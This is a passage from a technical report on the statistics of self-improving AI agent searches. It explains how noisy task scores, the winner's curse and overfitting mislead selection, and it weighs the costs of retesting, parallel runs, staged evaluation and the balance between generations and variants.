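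The evidence for BudgetAPO's individual parts is weaker. With Gemma-4-31B, using 20 questions for every benchmark lowered the average score by 1.8 points, and drawing new questions at each step lowered it by 1.4. Most of both losses came from HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark. BudgetAPO's score there had a standard deviation of 6 points across the three runs. Without HotpotQA, the losses shrink to about 0.6 and 0.1 points. BudgetAPO used only 10 questions on HotpotQA, which allowed 11 steps instead of 5. The extra steps may have mattered more than the more precise scores that 20 questions would give.

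Larger budgets didn't help BudgetAPO much: with Gemma-4-31B, it scored between 71.2% and 71.6% at budgets from 250 to 1,000 calls. One possible reason is that the test set stays the same size, so the system can try more prompts but can't detect smaller improvements. All of these results come from text benchmarks with short answers. For an agent with long task runs, even 250 would be a large budget.

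### Why small gains are so expensive to detect

Detecting a gain half as large requires half the standard error. Because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, this takes four times as many runs. The table below applies the two formulas at success rates near 50%. The last column gives the cost of running both variants on the shared tasks at $0.12 per run.

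| True gain | Runs per variant, separate tasks | Shared tasks, 20% disagreement | Cost on shared tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 392 | 157 | $38 |
| 5 points | 1,568 | 627 | $150 |
| 2.5 points | 6,272 | 2,509 | $602 |
| 1 point | 39,200 | 15,680 | $3,763 |

Telling two variants apart takes fewer runs when success rates are close to 0% or 100%, because p(1 − p) is smaller there. Detecting an improvement from 90% to 95% takes about 430 runs per variant on separate tasks. But an agent that already solves 90% of its tasks has at most 10 points left to gain, so its future improvements will tend to be small. Harder tasks leave more room for improvement, though they usually take longer to run.

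In the search by Tian and colleagues, the average accepted edit improved the score by too little to detect reliably. They gave each variant four passes over the 48 tasks, or 192 task runs, and treated differences below 0.035 as noise. Over 13 rounds, their smaller model's score rose from 0.156 to 0.292. Ten rounds produced an accepted edit, so the average gain was about 0.014 per edit, less than half the noise threshold. Confirming a gain of that size would take more than 40 passes, or about 2,000 task runs, per variant.

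The search still worked, partly because its rules didn't require proof of improvement. A variant could pass if its average score fell by no more than 0.02 and certain kinds of failure didn't become much more common. The total gain was large enough to measure, and a separate test on 72 held-out tasks found an improvement of 0.133. The changes responsible are harder to identify, because when Tian and colleagues tested parts of the scaffold separately, most of those that enforced rules on the agent had effects too small to distinguish from noise.

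## How noisy scores lead to the wrong variant being kept

A search usually tests many variants and builds on the one with the highest score. That score probably overstates how well the variant performs, because the highest score is usually due partly to luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

### The luckiest of twenty equal variants

Suppose a model writes 20 variants that all have a true success rate of 50%, and each is tested on a separate set of 50 tasks. The standard error of each score is 7.1 points. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top variant will score about 63%. This looks like a 13-point gain, but the same variant would score about 50% in a second test.

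The expected lead grows with the number of variants and shrinks with the number of tasks:

| Equally good variants | Lead of the luckiest, 50 tasks each | Lead of the luckiest, 200 tasks each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 points | 2.0 points |
| 5 | 8.2 points | 4.1 points |
| 20 | 13.2 points | 6.6 points |
| 100 | 17.7 points | 8.9 points |

If all 20 variants run on the same 50 tasks and any two get different results on 20% of them, luck puts the highest score about 8 points above the average instead of 13.

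Real variants also differ in quality. Let s be the standard deviation of their true fitness and e the standard deviation of the noise in their scores. The reliability of the scores is then

h² = s²/(s² + e²).

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, show that the highest-scoring of K variants leads the average by κ√(s² + e²), where s is the standard deviation of the variants' true scores, e is the standard deviation of the measurement noise, and κ is the expected highest of K standard normal draws. Only the fraction h² = s²/(s² + e²) of that lead is real. Animal breeders use the same relation to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit. With 20 variants, s = 3 points and e = 4.5 points, the winner leads by 10 points, of which 3 are real. Testing on four times as many tasks would halve e, which would reduce the lead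 to 7 points but increase the real part to 4.5.

To check the formula, Hu and Tang had models from the Qwen family rewrite their own instructions, four rewrites at a time. The tasks were sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting messages from bank customers (Banking77) and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). Hu and Tang also scored every rewrite on 600 held-out questions. When they picked the winner on 16 questions, its real lead over the average rewrite was 1% to 51% of its measured lead, depending on the model and task. The formula predicted this share to within about 6 percentage points on average, across tests of 8 to 256 questions.

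### Three searches that lost to a majority vote

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found the same problem in scaffold search. They compared three ways of designing scaffolds for AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions a year. ADAS, with its fixed meta-agent, could make up to 90 evaluations. ShinkaEvolve, a more elaborate system for evolving programs, tested about 60 scaffolds. Plain random sampling, which repeatedly asks a model for scaffolds without showing it earlier attempts, tested 50.

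The scaffolds could call OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano at most ten times per question. Each evaluation during the search ran the 2024 questions three times each, for a total of 90 runs. The 2025 questions were the held-out test. For comparison, Gideoni and colleagues wrote a simple scaffold by hand that sends the model the same question five or ten times and returns the most common answer.

The accuracy of all three chosen scaffolds fell by more than 10% between the search questions and the test questions, compared with about 5% for the majority votes. The majority votes had not been chosen for a high score, so their drop probably reflects harder questions in 2025. They also beat the scaffolds from all three searches on those questions.

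Gideoni and colleagues then ran the chosen scaffolds ten times on each question. The scaffolds were less accurate on the 2024 questions than they had been on the same questions during the search. Random sampling had looked like the best of the three searches, but its lead over ShinkaEvolve disappeared. One run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 0.49 probability of beating one run of random sampling's, with ties counting as half.

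Luck alone could produce a drop of this size. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation of the five-answer majority vote's accuracy to 0.5 points takes more than 60 runs per question. With three runs, the standard deviation would be about 2.2 points, and the best of 50 equally good scaffolds would score about 5 points above their true accuracy. That is roughly how much more the searches lost than the majority votes, which lost 5%. The experiment covers only one small model and one kind of question, but it used 90 task runs per variant, more than most of the coding searches did.

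### How errors build up along a lineage

Keeping a variant that won by luck does more harm when later variants are built from it. Suppose every edit lowers the true success rate by 2 points, and the search keeps an edited variant if it beats its parent on 50 new tasks. If one succeeds where the other fails on 20% of tasks, the edited variant will still win about 32% of the time. The agent loses about 0.64 points per generation on average, or 13 points over 20 generations, even though the log shows every accepted edit as an improvement.

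In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) counted such mistakes in prompt searches for three small Qwen2.5 models solving school maths problems. A separate model proposed one prompt edit per round, and the search kept any edit that raised the score on a fixed set of 40 problems. The starting prompts had little room for improvement, yet the searches accepted 13 to 21 edits per run on average. On 120 other problems, 72% to 100% of the accepted edits brought no gain. The weakest model's score fell by 4.9 points overall, while the strongest model's score did not fall.

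These results show that the simple rule accepts many useless edits, but the evidence that agents get steadily worse is weaker. Each model had only three runs, and the count of false improvements includes edits with no effect. Hu and Tang saw a similar decline in their early runs, but it didn't reappear in a larger experiment whose hypotheses they had fixed in advance. In that experiment, the Banking77 agents finished 0.6 points below where they started, which is within the margin of error, while their scores on the 16 questions used for selection rose by 12.5 points.

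An inflated score can also block real improvements. Suppose the current agent has a true success rate of 50% but scored 60% on its 50 tasks. A new variant with a true rate of 55% has only about a 20% chance of beating that score. If the current agent had scored 50%, the chance would be about 70%. The better variant will usually be rejected until someone retests the current agent.

Hu and Tang measured how this inflation grows when a search reuses the same questions. The table shows how far the current agent's score exceeded its held-out accuracy, minus the same gap for the starting prompt.

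| Questions used for selection | Generations 1–3 | Generations 4–10 | Generations 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.6 points | 11.8 points | 13.6 points |
| 64 | 3.6 points | 5.9 points | 7.2 points |
| 256 | 0.0 points | 0.7 points | 1.7 points |

It is less clear how many good variants this inflation keeps out. When a child is tested on the same questions as its parent, some of the same luck may raise its score too, which makes the parent easier to beat. In the later generations, 14% of variants seemed slightly better than the current agent on the held-out questions, and the search accepted almost none of them. But those gains were all below 1.8 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Hu and Tang tried drawing new questions every generation in one setting, with three runs, and it didn't raise the final gain.

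Keeping an archive makes these errors matter less, since a lucky variant doesn't replace the others, but the search still spends extra effort on it. Under the Darwin Gödel Machine's formula for choosing parents, scoring 60% instead of 50% raises the weight of a variant with no children from 0.50 to 0.73.

### When the gain is real but only on the search tasks

In the AIME experiment, the chosen scaffolds lost some of their advantage when rerun on the same questions. An overfitted variant would keep its advantage on a rerun, because it really is better at those tasks. For example, an instruction to check one Django setting might fix two of the search tasks every time and help with nothing else.

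If F(v) is a variant's fitness and F_S(v) is its expected score on the search tasks S, the error in its score has two parts:

score − F(v) = [score − F_S(v)] + [F_S(v) − F(v)].

The first part is prediction noise. The second is the variant's advantage on those particular tasks, which only new tasks can reveal.

Most of the inflation in Hu and Tang's experiment came from the choice of questions, because their models usually gave the same answer each time. With 16 questions for selection, final scores exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The model writing the edits saw failures from a separate set of questions, so it couldn't tailor its edits to the 16. Repeatedly keeping whichever variant scored best on those 16 was enough to produce the larger gap.

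Using more questions improved the agents in some cases and only made their scores more accurate in others. The smaller model's real gain on TREC rose from 13.7 points with 16 questions to 24.2 with 256, but on GSM8K there was no clear difference. With GEPA, the optimiser that often returned its starting prompt at 250 calls, the number of questions had little effect on the real gain. With 16 validation questions, the measured gain on TREC was 38.8 points when the real gain was 19.2. On GSM8K, the measured gain was 6.2 points for a prompt that was really 0.9 points worse.

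In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier work for reporting results on the same benchmark used for the search. They also point out that a search attempts every task many times, so a fair comparison should give an unchanged agent the same number of attempts. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and gave each method five attempts per task.

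Two methods kept the original scaffold. One made five independent attempts and chose among them, and the other revised its solution four times. Harness evolution improved one scaffold for all the tasks, while "harness scaling" rewrote the scaffold separately for each task. The table gives the three models' average success rates, first when the agents had to judge their own work and then when they could use the benchmark's tests.

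| Method | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Repeated revision of the solution | 69.3% | 76.9% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 75.5% |

Harness evolution came last among the four methods both times. The comparison with tests is somewhat unfair to it, though, because the other methods could use each task's tests to pick a correct solution. An agent working on a new problem rarely has such tests, but a better scaffold would still help it.

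A separate experiment on new tasks is therefore more informative. Wang and colleagues evolved scaffolds on 45 tasks, used 10 others to choose the best one and tested it on the remaining 34. The average success rate was 63.2% both before and after evolution. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4.

They attribute this result to overfitting, but the evidence is weak. Even when the search and the final test used the same tasks, evolution had gained only 2.1 points, so there was little improvement to lose. Ten tasks are also far too few to identify the best scaffold, and 34 are too few to rule out a real gain of several points. Both Darzi and colleagues and Tian and colleagues did find improvements on held-back tasks. Terminal-Bench may leave less room for better scaffolds because, as Wang and colleagues note, a command-line tool and a basic prompt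 are enough for most of the tasks these models can solve.

Scaffold changes helped much more in long games. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, where an agent must work out unfamiliar rules by playing, rewriting the scaffold during play raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43.3 to 77.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2. On five games from the EdgeBench benchmark, the gains were 6.4 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.9 for GPT-5.4. In both cases, each scaffold only had to work for the game the agent developed it in, so fitting the task closely was an advantage.

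### What the corrections cost

The cheapest correction makes the reported gain more accurate but doesn't change which variant the search kept, which may be the wrong one. Hu and Tang suggest testing the starting agent and the final one on 64 questions not used in the search. This takes 128 extra runs, a tenth of the number their 16-question searches used to test variants. It removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still as large as many of the gains. The extra runs would cost about $15 at $0.12 each, the price in Fu and colleagues' search.

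Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a more thorough method called SIREN. After the search, SIREN runs every shortlisted variant on every question in a separate set, so 10 variants and 200 questions would take 2,000 extra runs. It then repeatedly splits the results in half, weights the variants by their scores on one half and measures them on the other. The splits need no further runs.

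In tests with prompts for maths and law questions, the best variant's score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value. Much of that gap may reflect a real advantage rather than luck, because the reference is close to the shortlist's average. SIREN's weights were so even that a variant scoring 10 points higher got only about 10% more weight. Zhang and colleagues got a better estimate of the luck by choosing the winner on one half of the set and scoring it on the other. That score was only 0.7 to 0.9 points below the winner's score on the full set.

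Retesting the leading variants can improve the choice itself. Gideoni and colleagues calculate that reducing the standard deviation of every scaffold's score to 0.5 points would cost over 20 times as much as the usual three runs per question. They recommend an evaluation cascade, which gives every variant a short test and only the best ones a longer test. Testing 50 scaffolds with 90 runs each, then the top ten with another 300 each, takes 7,500 runs, compared with 15,000 if all 50 got the longer test. With a cascade, random sampling found a scaffold about as good as the ten-answer majority vote. The best score among the ten retested scaffolds will still be partly due to luck, so the winner's final score should come from new questions.

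A search can also require stronger evidence before it accepts an edit. ZayxShawn's PACE runs parent and child on the same tasks and places imaginary bets on the child. The stake starts at 1, grows by half whenever only the child solves a task, and shrinks by half whenever only the parent does. PACE accepts the child if the stake reaches 20, so an edit that brings no improvement has at most a 5% chance of being accepted. In an experiment with one large improvement hidden among the proposed edits, PACE accepted only that edit. It used about 18% fewer runs than the simple rule because it could stop early.

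PACE's drawback is that it misses small gains. With 50 tasks and 20% disagreement, there are about 10 tasks on which only one variant succeeds, and the child has to win the first eight of these to be accepted. A child that is 5 points better has about a 2% chance of doing so, whereas the simple rule would accept it about 74% of the time.

*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) counts the tasks an edit fixes separately from those it breaks, because an average score can hide the damage. An edit that fixes 11 tasks and breaks 10 raises the average, even though it damages much of what already worked. SAGE accepts an edit only if its wins outnumber its losses by more than chance would explain and the share of solved tasks it breaks stays within a limit. Eight wins and no losses pass the statistical test, but five wins and three losses don't. In experiments on agents that edit their own written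 instructions, a simple rule based on the average score accepted edits that broke between 2.5% and 42.8% of the tasks the agent had been solving. SAGE reduced this share in 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and it had the highest final score in all 20. Some of the tasks counted as broken may only reflect randomness in the agent's runs.

Hu and Tang found no such benefit from stricter rules. In their searches with 16 questions, choosing a variant on half the questions and confirming it on the other half finished 1.6 points below the simple rule, a difference that could be chance. An ordinary significance test missed 7 to 12 points of real improvement on TREC because it rejected nearly every variant. Those searches began with a one-sentence prompt, so early edits often brought large gains that a strict rule could reject. Stricter rules should do better once an agent is good and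 most edits make it worse, but Hu and Tang didn't test that case.

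## How testing sets the length of a generation

Testing each variant on more tasks makes a search more likely to keep a good one, but it also makes every generation longer. A small mathematical model, made for this report with assumed rather than measured inputs, illustrates this trade-off.

### Eight variants on one machine

Suppose the proposer writes M variants of the current agent, one machine runs each variant on n tasks, and the variant with the highest score becomes the next agent. If writing a variant takes c minutes, a task run takes t minutes and nothing happens in parallel, the generation time is

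G = M(c + nt).

The expected change in fitness over one generation is

ΔF = iσ√(n/(n + k)) − μ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the variants' true fitness, and i is the selection intensity, which is the expected maximum of M draws from a standard normal distribution. The ratio k is the noise variance of a single task run divided by σ², and μ is the amount by which an average edit lowers fitness.

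The first term is the real part of the winner's lead in Hu and Tang's formula, with i for their κ, σ for their s and h² for the reliability, n/(n + k). Animal breeders call this relation the breeder's equation, R = h²S, where S is the selected parents' lead and R is their offspring's gain. Here S = iσ/h, so R = iσh.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives the Price equation, which splits the change in a population's average fitness into a selection term and a mutation term. The mutation term covers the harm that edits do before selection acts. Average fitness can fall only if this harm outweighs the gain from selection.

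In the worked example, M is 8, so i is about 1.42. The variants' true success rates have a standard deviation of 5 points (σ = 0.05), and the average edit lowers the success rate by 2 points (μ = 0.02). Near 50% success, one task run has a variance of 0.25, so k = 0.25/0.0025 = 100. Writing a variant takes 4 minutes, and a task run takes 10 minutes.

| Runs per variant | Generation time | Expected change per generation | Expected change per day |
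|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.2 hours | −0.45 points | −1.49 points |
| 10 | 13.9 hours | +0.15 points | +0.25 points |
| 28 | 37.9 hours | +1.33 points | +0.84 points |
| 50 | 67.2 hours | +2.11 points | +0.75 points |
| 100 | 133.9 hours | +3.03 points | +0.54 points |

With fewer than about 9 runs per variant, the lineage gets worse because selection is too inaccurate to make up for the harm from editing. The gain per hour peaks at about 28 runs per variant. A generation then lasts about 38 hours, of which writing takes 32 minutes. If each edit took 15 minutes, which is closer to the measured time for scaffolds, the generation with the highest gain per hour would last 41 hours, and testing would still take 95% of it.

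Twenty-eight runs are far too few to show that a particular winner is better than its parent. In this example, the new agent would be worse than its parent in about four out of ten generations. The lineage still improves because the gains outweigh the losses on average.

The best generation length depends heavily on how much the variants differ. If σ is 3 points instead of 5, k rises to 278. The lineage then needs 78 runs per variant to avoid getting worse, and the gain per hour peaks at about 210 runs, which makes each generation last nearly 12 days. Even if the average harm shrank in proportion, to 1.2 points, the best generation would last about 100 hours. An agent whose remaining improvements are small therefore needs longer generations as well as more of them.

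Running all eight variants on the same tasks shortens the generation. If each pair of variants gets different results on 20% of the tasks, the effective k falls from 100 to 40. The best number of runs per variant is then about 11, and the generation takes 15 hours.

In the model, the top variant always replaces its parent, even if the parent performs better. A search that can keep the parent is less likely to get worse over time, but it has to test the parent too. Harris proves a related result for populations of self-designing programs. If fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of unchanged copies, average fitness approaches the highest level the population can reach. Without conditions of this kind, average fitness can fall towards zero.

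### What parallel runs save

Task runs don't depend on one another, so they can happen at the same time. Eight machines could each write and test one variant. With 224 machines, all 224 task runs in the example could start as soon as the variants were ready, and the generation would take 14 minutes.

| Machines | Generation time | Generations per week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.9 hours | 4 |
| 8 | 4.7 hours | 35 |
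| 20 | 2.1 hours | 81 |
| 224 | 14 minutes | 720 |

Running tests in parallel doesn't change the cost of a generation, which is about $28 at the prices in Fu and colleagues' search, $0.12 for each run and each edit. Running generations for a week would cost about $120 on one machine and about $20,000 on 224. About 28 runs also gives the most improvement per dollar, so parallel running removes the time limit but doesn't make the agent cheaper to improve.

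A gain of 1.33 points per generation couldn't continue for 720 generations, because it would add up to more than 950 points on a scale that ends at 100. The useful differences between variants would shrink long before then, so each generation would need more runs to detect them.

Slow runs are one obstacle to such short generations. Suppose one run in a hundred takes an hour instead of ten minutes. On a single machine, these runs would lengthen the 38-hour generation by about 5%. With 224 machines, there is a 90% chance that at least one run takes an hour, so most generations would last 64 minutes instead of 14.

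A stricter time limit would shorten the wait, but it could also reject strong agents for being slow. To avoid this, *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos et al., 2026) allowed five hours for each edit and each test in its largest experiment, compared with one hour per run in its smaller ones. If a search had to wait for the slowest edit and then the slowest test, a generation could take ten hours, no matter how many machines it used.

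Model providers also limit how many tokens a customer can use per minute. When Ren and colleagues reran the Darwin Gödel Machine, it used about 3.6 million tokens per task run, including the tokens for writing edits. At that rate, completing 224 runs in ten minutes would use about 80 million tokens per minute.

Researchers who host the model themselves need enough hardware instead. Xing, He and colleagues (*Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, 2026) ran models with up to 14 billion parameters on one data-centre graphics processor, an H100, with at most 16 calls at a time. At that rate, handling 224 calls at once would take 14 H100s. Actual searches have been less parallel than that. Fu and colleagues' 20-edit search with o3-mini used 59 hours of processor time and finished in 2.1 hours, so it kept about 28 processors busy on average.

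### Writing and testing at the same time

A search has to wait for its slowest run only if it works in complete generations. The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead writes a new agent or runs one existing agent on one task whenever a processor becomes free, using the results available so far. The Darwin Gödel Machine always tests a new agent on a batch of tasks right after writing it, even if the agent fails the first nine tasks.

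After N completed task runs, the search writes another agent if it has no more than N^0.6 agents. Otherwise, it runs another test. This allows about 10 agents after 50 runs and 55 after 800, when the average is 14 to 15 runs per agent. In Ren and colleagues' rerun, the system attempted about 59 edits in 800 runs, close to the 55 this rule allows.

To choose which agent to edit, the system pools the results of each agent and all its descendants, a group that biologists call a clade. The clade's score is

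successes in the clade / (successes + failures in the clade).

If an agent solved 4 of 10 tasks and its two children solved 7 and 8 of 10, the parent's clade score, which pools all three agents' results, is 19/30, or 63%. Pooling reduces noise because it uses 30 results instead of 10. It also raises the score of an agent whose descendants do well, even if the agent's own results are mediocre.

The system then uses Thompson sampling, which chooses agents at random in proportion to the probability that each is the best. For a clade with s successes and f failures, it draws a plausible success rate from the distribution Beta(τ(1 + s), τ(1 + f)), and it edits the agent with the highest draw. When τ = 1, the draws for a clade with 6 successes in 10 runs have a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, compared with about 5 for a clade with 60 successes in 100 runs. The less-tested clade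 is therefore more likely to get a very high draw and another edit. As the budget runs out, τ rises, the draws vary less and the search concentrates on the clades with the best results.

The search chooses which agent to test in the same way, except that it counts only the agent's own results. At the end, it returns the agent with the highest low-end estimate of its success rate. If that estimate is the first percentile, an agent that succeeded in 5 of 5 runs gets about 46%, and one that succeeded in 45 of 50 gets about 76%.

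The formula gives an untested agent a random number between 0 and 1, so an agent could in principle become a parent before it finishes any task. A generation can then be as short as one edit. But testing still limits how many agents the search can write, because doubling the number of agents takes about 3.2 times as many task runs.

Judging agents by their descendants has some theoretical support. In Harris's analysis, a program's long-run success depends on how well its descendants reproduce, which may differ from its own immediate fitness. Similarly, in biology, organisms on a low, broad fitness peak can outcompete those on a high, narrow one, because mutations push offspring off the narrow peak.

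Wang and colleagues also checked how well different scores predict the best result among an agent's descendants. To avoid circularity, they left the agent's own results and the branch containing that best descendant out of its clade score. The clade score's correlation with the best result was 0.78 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.63 on Polyglot. The correlations for an agent's own benchmark score, which the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA use, were 0.27 to 0.44.

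Those figures give more weight to agents with more test results. Without the weighting, the clade score's advantage on SWE-bench was much smaller, with a correlation of 0.51 against 0.41 and 0.44. The correlations also come from separate searches, and the "best" descendant in each may have been partly lucky.

### Results and biased samples

The table compares the three systems at a budget of 800 task runs, all starting from the same agent. The hours are the processor time allocated to each search.

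| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Processor hours | Polyglot | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | Did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The reduction in processor time is large, and much of it probably comes from less waiting, since the number of task runs was the same. The evidence that the Huxley-Gödel Machine finds better agents is weaker. Its lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench is two tasks out of 60, well within the noise. The Polyglot percentages are consistent with a set of 59 tasks, where the lead would also be two tasks.

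A larger search used 8,000 task runs on all of SWE-bench Verified and raised GPT-5 mini's success rate from 53.2% to 61.4%. On the 207 tasks from the related SWE-bench Lite that weren't in the search, the rate rose from 34.8% to 40.1%, or about 11 more tasks solved, so some of the improvement seems to carry over to new bugs.

Fu and colleagues criticise the Huxley-Gödel Machine for testing agents on randomly drawn tasks, because an agent can score well just by getting easy ones. The system gives up paired comparisons in exchange for flexibility. Fu and colleagues' own system, SIFT, also writes and tests in parallel, but it gives every agent that passes a short initial check the same 50 tasks. This makes scores easier to compare but increases the risk of overfitting to those tasks.

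Wang and colleagues describe another bias, which comes from using results as soon as they arrive. Easy tasks tend to finish first, so an agent with few results looks better than it is. Many agents succeeded on all of their first ten completed tasks, and then their success rates dropped quickly. The bias was barely noticeable after 50 runs. But in an 800-run search the average agent gets only about 15 runs, so the bias could affect many of the choices.

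With the same Qwen3 model running the tasks, SIFT scored 31.1% on the full Polyglot benchmark using 224 processor hours, compared with the Huxley-Gödel Machine's reported 30.5% and 347 hours. The difference in accuracy is too small to show which way of choosing tasks is better. Fu and colleagues found that most of SIFT's speed-up came from writing and testing in parallel, and a smaller part came from its judge model.

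### More variants or more runs each

With a fixed number of task runs, a search can test many variants briefly or a few thoroughly. The table applies the model to 224 runs in one generation. Testing more variants raises i, but each variant then gets fewer runs, which makes the choice among them less reliable.

| Variants | Runs per variant | Expected change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 112 | +0.1 points |
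| 4 | 56 | +1.1 points |
| 8 | 28 | +1.3 points |
| 16 | 14 | +1.1 points |
| 32 | 7 | +0.6 points |
| 224 | 1 | −0.6 points |

In 1988, J. Michael Fitzpatrick and John Grefenstette studied this trade-off in genetic algorithms, which evolve a population of candidate solutions. They showed that such an algorithm can search more efficiently with less accurate tests, because it can then test more candidates. It keeps many parents, so one candidate that scores well by luck does little harm. Useful features also appear in many candidates at once, so the errors in those candidates' scores partly cancel out. A search that keeps only one winner lacks this protection, which is why the last row of the table is negative.

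Xing and colleagues caution that the classical theory assumes random mutations. A language model draws on what it has learned about code and tends to repeat the same few ideas, so many of its variants may differ less from one another than the theory predicts.

*AdaEva* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this trade-off in searches that used language models to write algorithms for problems such as packing items into bins and planning routes. It compared six testing strategies, giving each search the same testing budget. Four strategies tried every algorithm on a fixed number of the available test problems (one, a quarter, half or all of them), and the other two tested in stages. The comparison covered 14 combinations of search system, problem type and model.

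The strategy of using all the test problems ranked in the bottom half in 12 of the 14 combinations. In one of the route-planning searches, it took 640 tests per generation, so the budget allowed only ten generations. That search used nearly its whole budget to match what the other strategies had reached in the first third.

Using a single test problem worked very well for some tasks and badly for others. For bin packing, the algorithms ranked in the same order on every test problem, so one was enough. The rankings varied more on a set of 24 mathematical functions, where the algorithm has to find the lowest point. Using a single test there gave an average score of 0.20, while every other strategy scored above 0.33. The staged methods were more consistent than using any fixed number of tests.

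Agents are closer to the second case, since the same agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time. Nguyen and colleagues also left the cost of writing out of their budget. If writing an edit costs as much as running a task, half the money in a search that tests each variant once goes to writing.

### What parallel variants can't replace

Many machines can test hundreds of variants at once, but each variant is an edit of an existing agent. An improvement that depends on an earlier one can therefore only come in a later generation.

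Xing and colleagues measured how much these successive generations add. Each search split a budget of C model calls into T generations of N variants, so C = TN. Each generation edited the best program so far. The programs solved three geometry problems, such as fitting 26 circles into a square. An exact formula scored each solution, so evaluation noise had almost no effect, and a score of 1 matched a published reference result.

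On the hardest problem, placing 11 points in a triangle, Qwen3-8B reached an average score of 0.34 when it wrote all 512 programs in a single generation. With the best split of the programs across generations, it reached 0.67. For packing circles, a single generation reached 0.989, and more generations raised the score only to 0.999. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, did not clearly benefit from extra generations on the two problems it attempted.

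To describe the results, Xing and colleagues fitted the equation

log(1 − V) = β₀ + a log T + b log N + c log T log N,

where V is the average final score and the other letters are fitted constants. A clearly negative c means that a balance of generations and variants works best. Solving the equation for 512 calls on a problem about spacing 16 points gives about 15 generations of 33 variants for Qwen3-8B, but 56 generations of 9 for the 14-billion-parameter version. The large difference between two related models makes the equation more useful as a description than as a rule for planning a search.

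Testing more variants per generation improves the chance of finding a good approach early, and running more generations refines it. In one circle-packing run with a single variant per generation, the model adjusted hand-made layouts for 437 generations and got stuck at 0.82. The score jumped to 0.98 when it tried a standard optimisation library, which another run had found at generation 13. On the 16-point problem, one run got stuck after settling on the same library early and made no progress for its last 504 generations, while others found a simple arrangement of two rings that scored 0.96.

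One compromise is to run several lineages and shift effort towards the most promising ones. Xing and colleagues did this by using Thompson sampling to choose among ten lineages. On the triangle problem, Qwen3-8B averaged 0.68 with a single lineage and 0.87 with this method, although the 0.87 had a standard error of 0.17. Choosing among the ten lineages at random gave 0.72.

*Frontier-Eng* (2026) found a clearer advantage for depth on simulator-scored engineering tasks, such as designing a battery-charging schedule. With a total budget of 256 steps, splitting one long chain into 16 short ones lowered the relative score from 1.00 to 0.91. Extra chains helped only when each one kept its full length, which requires a larger budget.

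The same experiments suggest that the chance of an improvement at step t falls roughly as 1/t. A chain of 256 steps would then produce only about 1.8 times as many improvements as a chain of 16, despite being 16 times as long.

The best balance between depth and breadth varies too much for a general rule. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) tested three search strategies on five optimisation tasks with many combinations of the two. The best balance changed with the strategy, the task and the total budget. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with a single run was the best with forty. On another, the best number of steps per run was well below common practice, so more runs would have been a better use of the budget.

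These studies score programs with fixed formulas or simulators, so they leave out the winner's curse, which gets worse as generations get wider.

The number of successive edits an improvement needs also sets a minimum search time. If an improvement needs 50 successive edits and each generation takes at least 14 minutes, the search needs almost 12 hours, however many machines it uses. If slow runs stretch each generation to 64 minutes, the search needs more than two days.

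## Spending fewer task runs on each variant

Adding machines shortens a generation but doesn't reduce the compute it uses. Using fewer task runs can reduce both time and compute, as long as the search still finds the good variants. Some runs can be skipped because a few are enough to expose the worst variants, and many tasks are unrelated to a particular edit. The risk is that a good variant scores badly by chance in its first few runs and never gets a longer test.

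### Testing in stages

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses an evaluation cascade. On SWE-bench, Zhang and colleagues tested agents in up to three stages:

| Stage | Additional tasks | Agents that take it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | All new agents |
| 2 | 50 | Agents that can still edit code |
| 3 | 140 | Agents that solved over 40% of the first 60 tasks and rank in the archive's top two |

Running all 80 new agents on 200 tasks would have taken 16,000 task runs, while the cascade took roughly 3,700. About 60% of the saving came from dropping the 39 agents that could no longer edit code, which did almost no harm to the search.

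The later thresholds can miss good agents. An agent with a true success rate of 45% has about a one-in-four chance of solving 40% or fewer of the 60 tasks, which would keep it out of the third stage. But it would stay in the archive and could still become a parent.

The Polyglot cascade was stricter, since an agent had to solve more than 40% of its first ten tasks to reach the 50-task test. The best agent from that search solved 30.7% of the full benchmark, and an agent at that level has only about a 16% chance of solving at least five of ten typical tasks. Either the first ten tasks were easier than average, or the cascade stopped testing many good agents after ten tasks.

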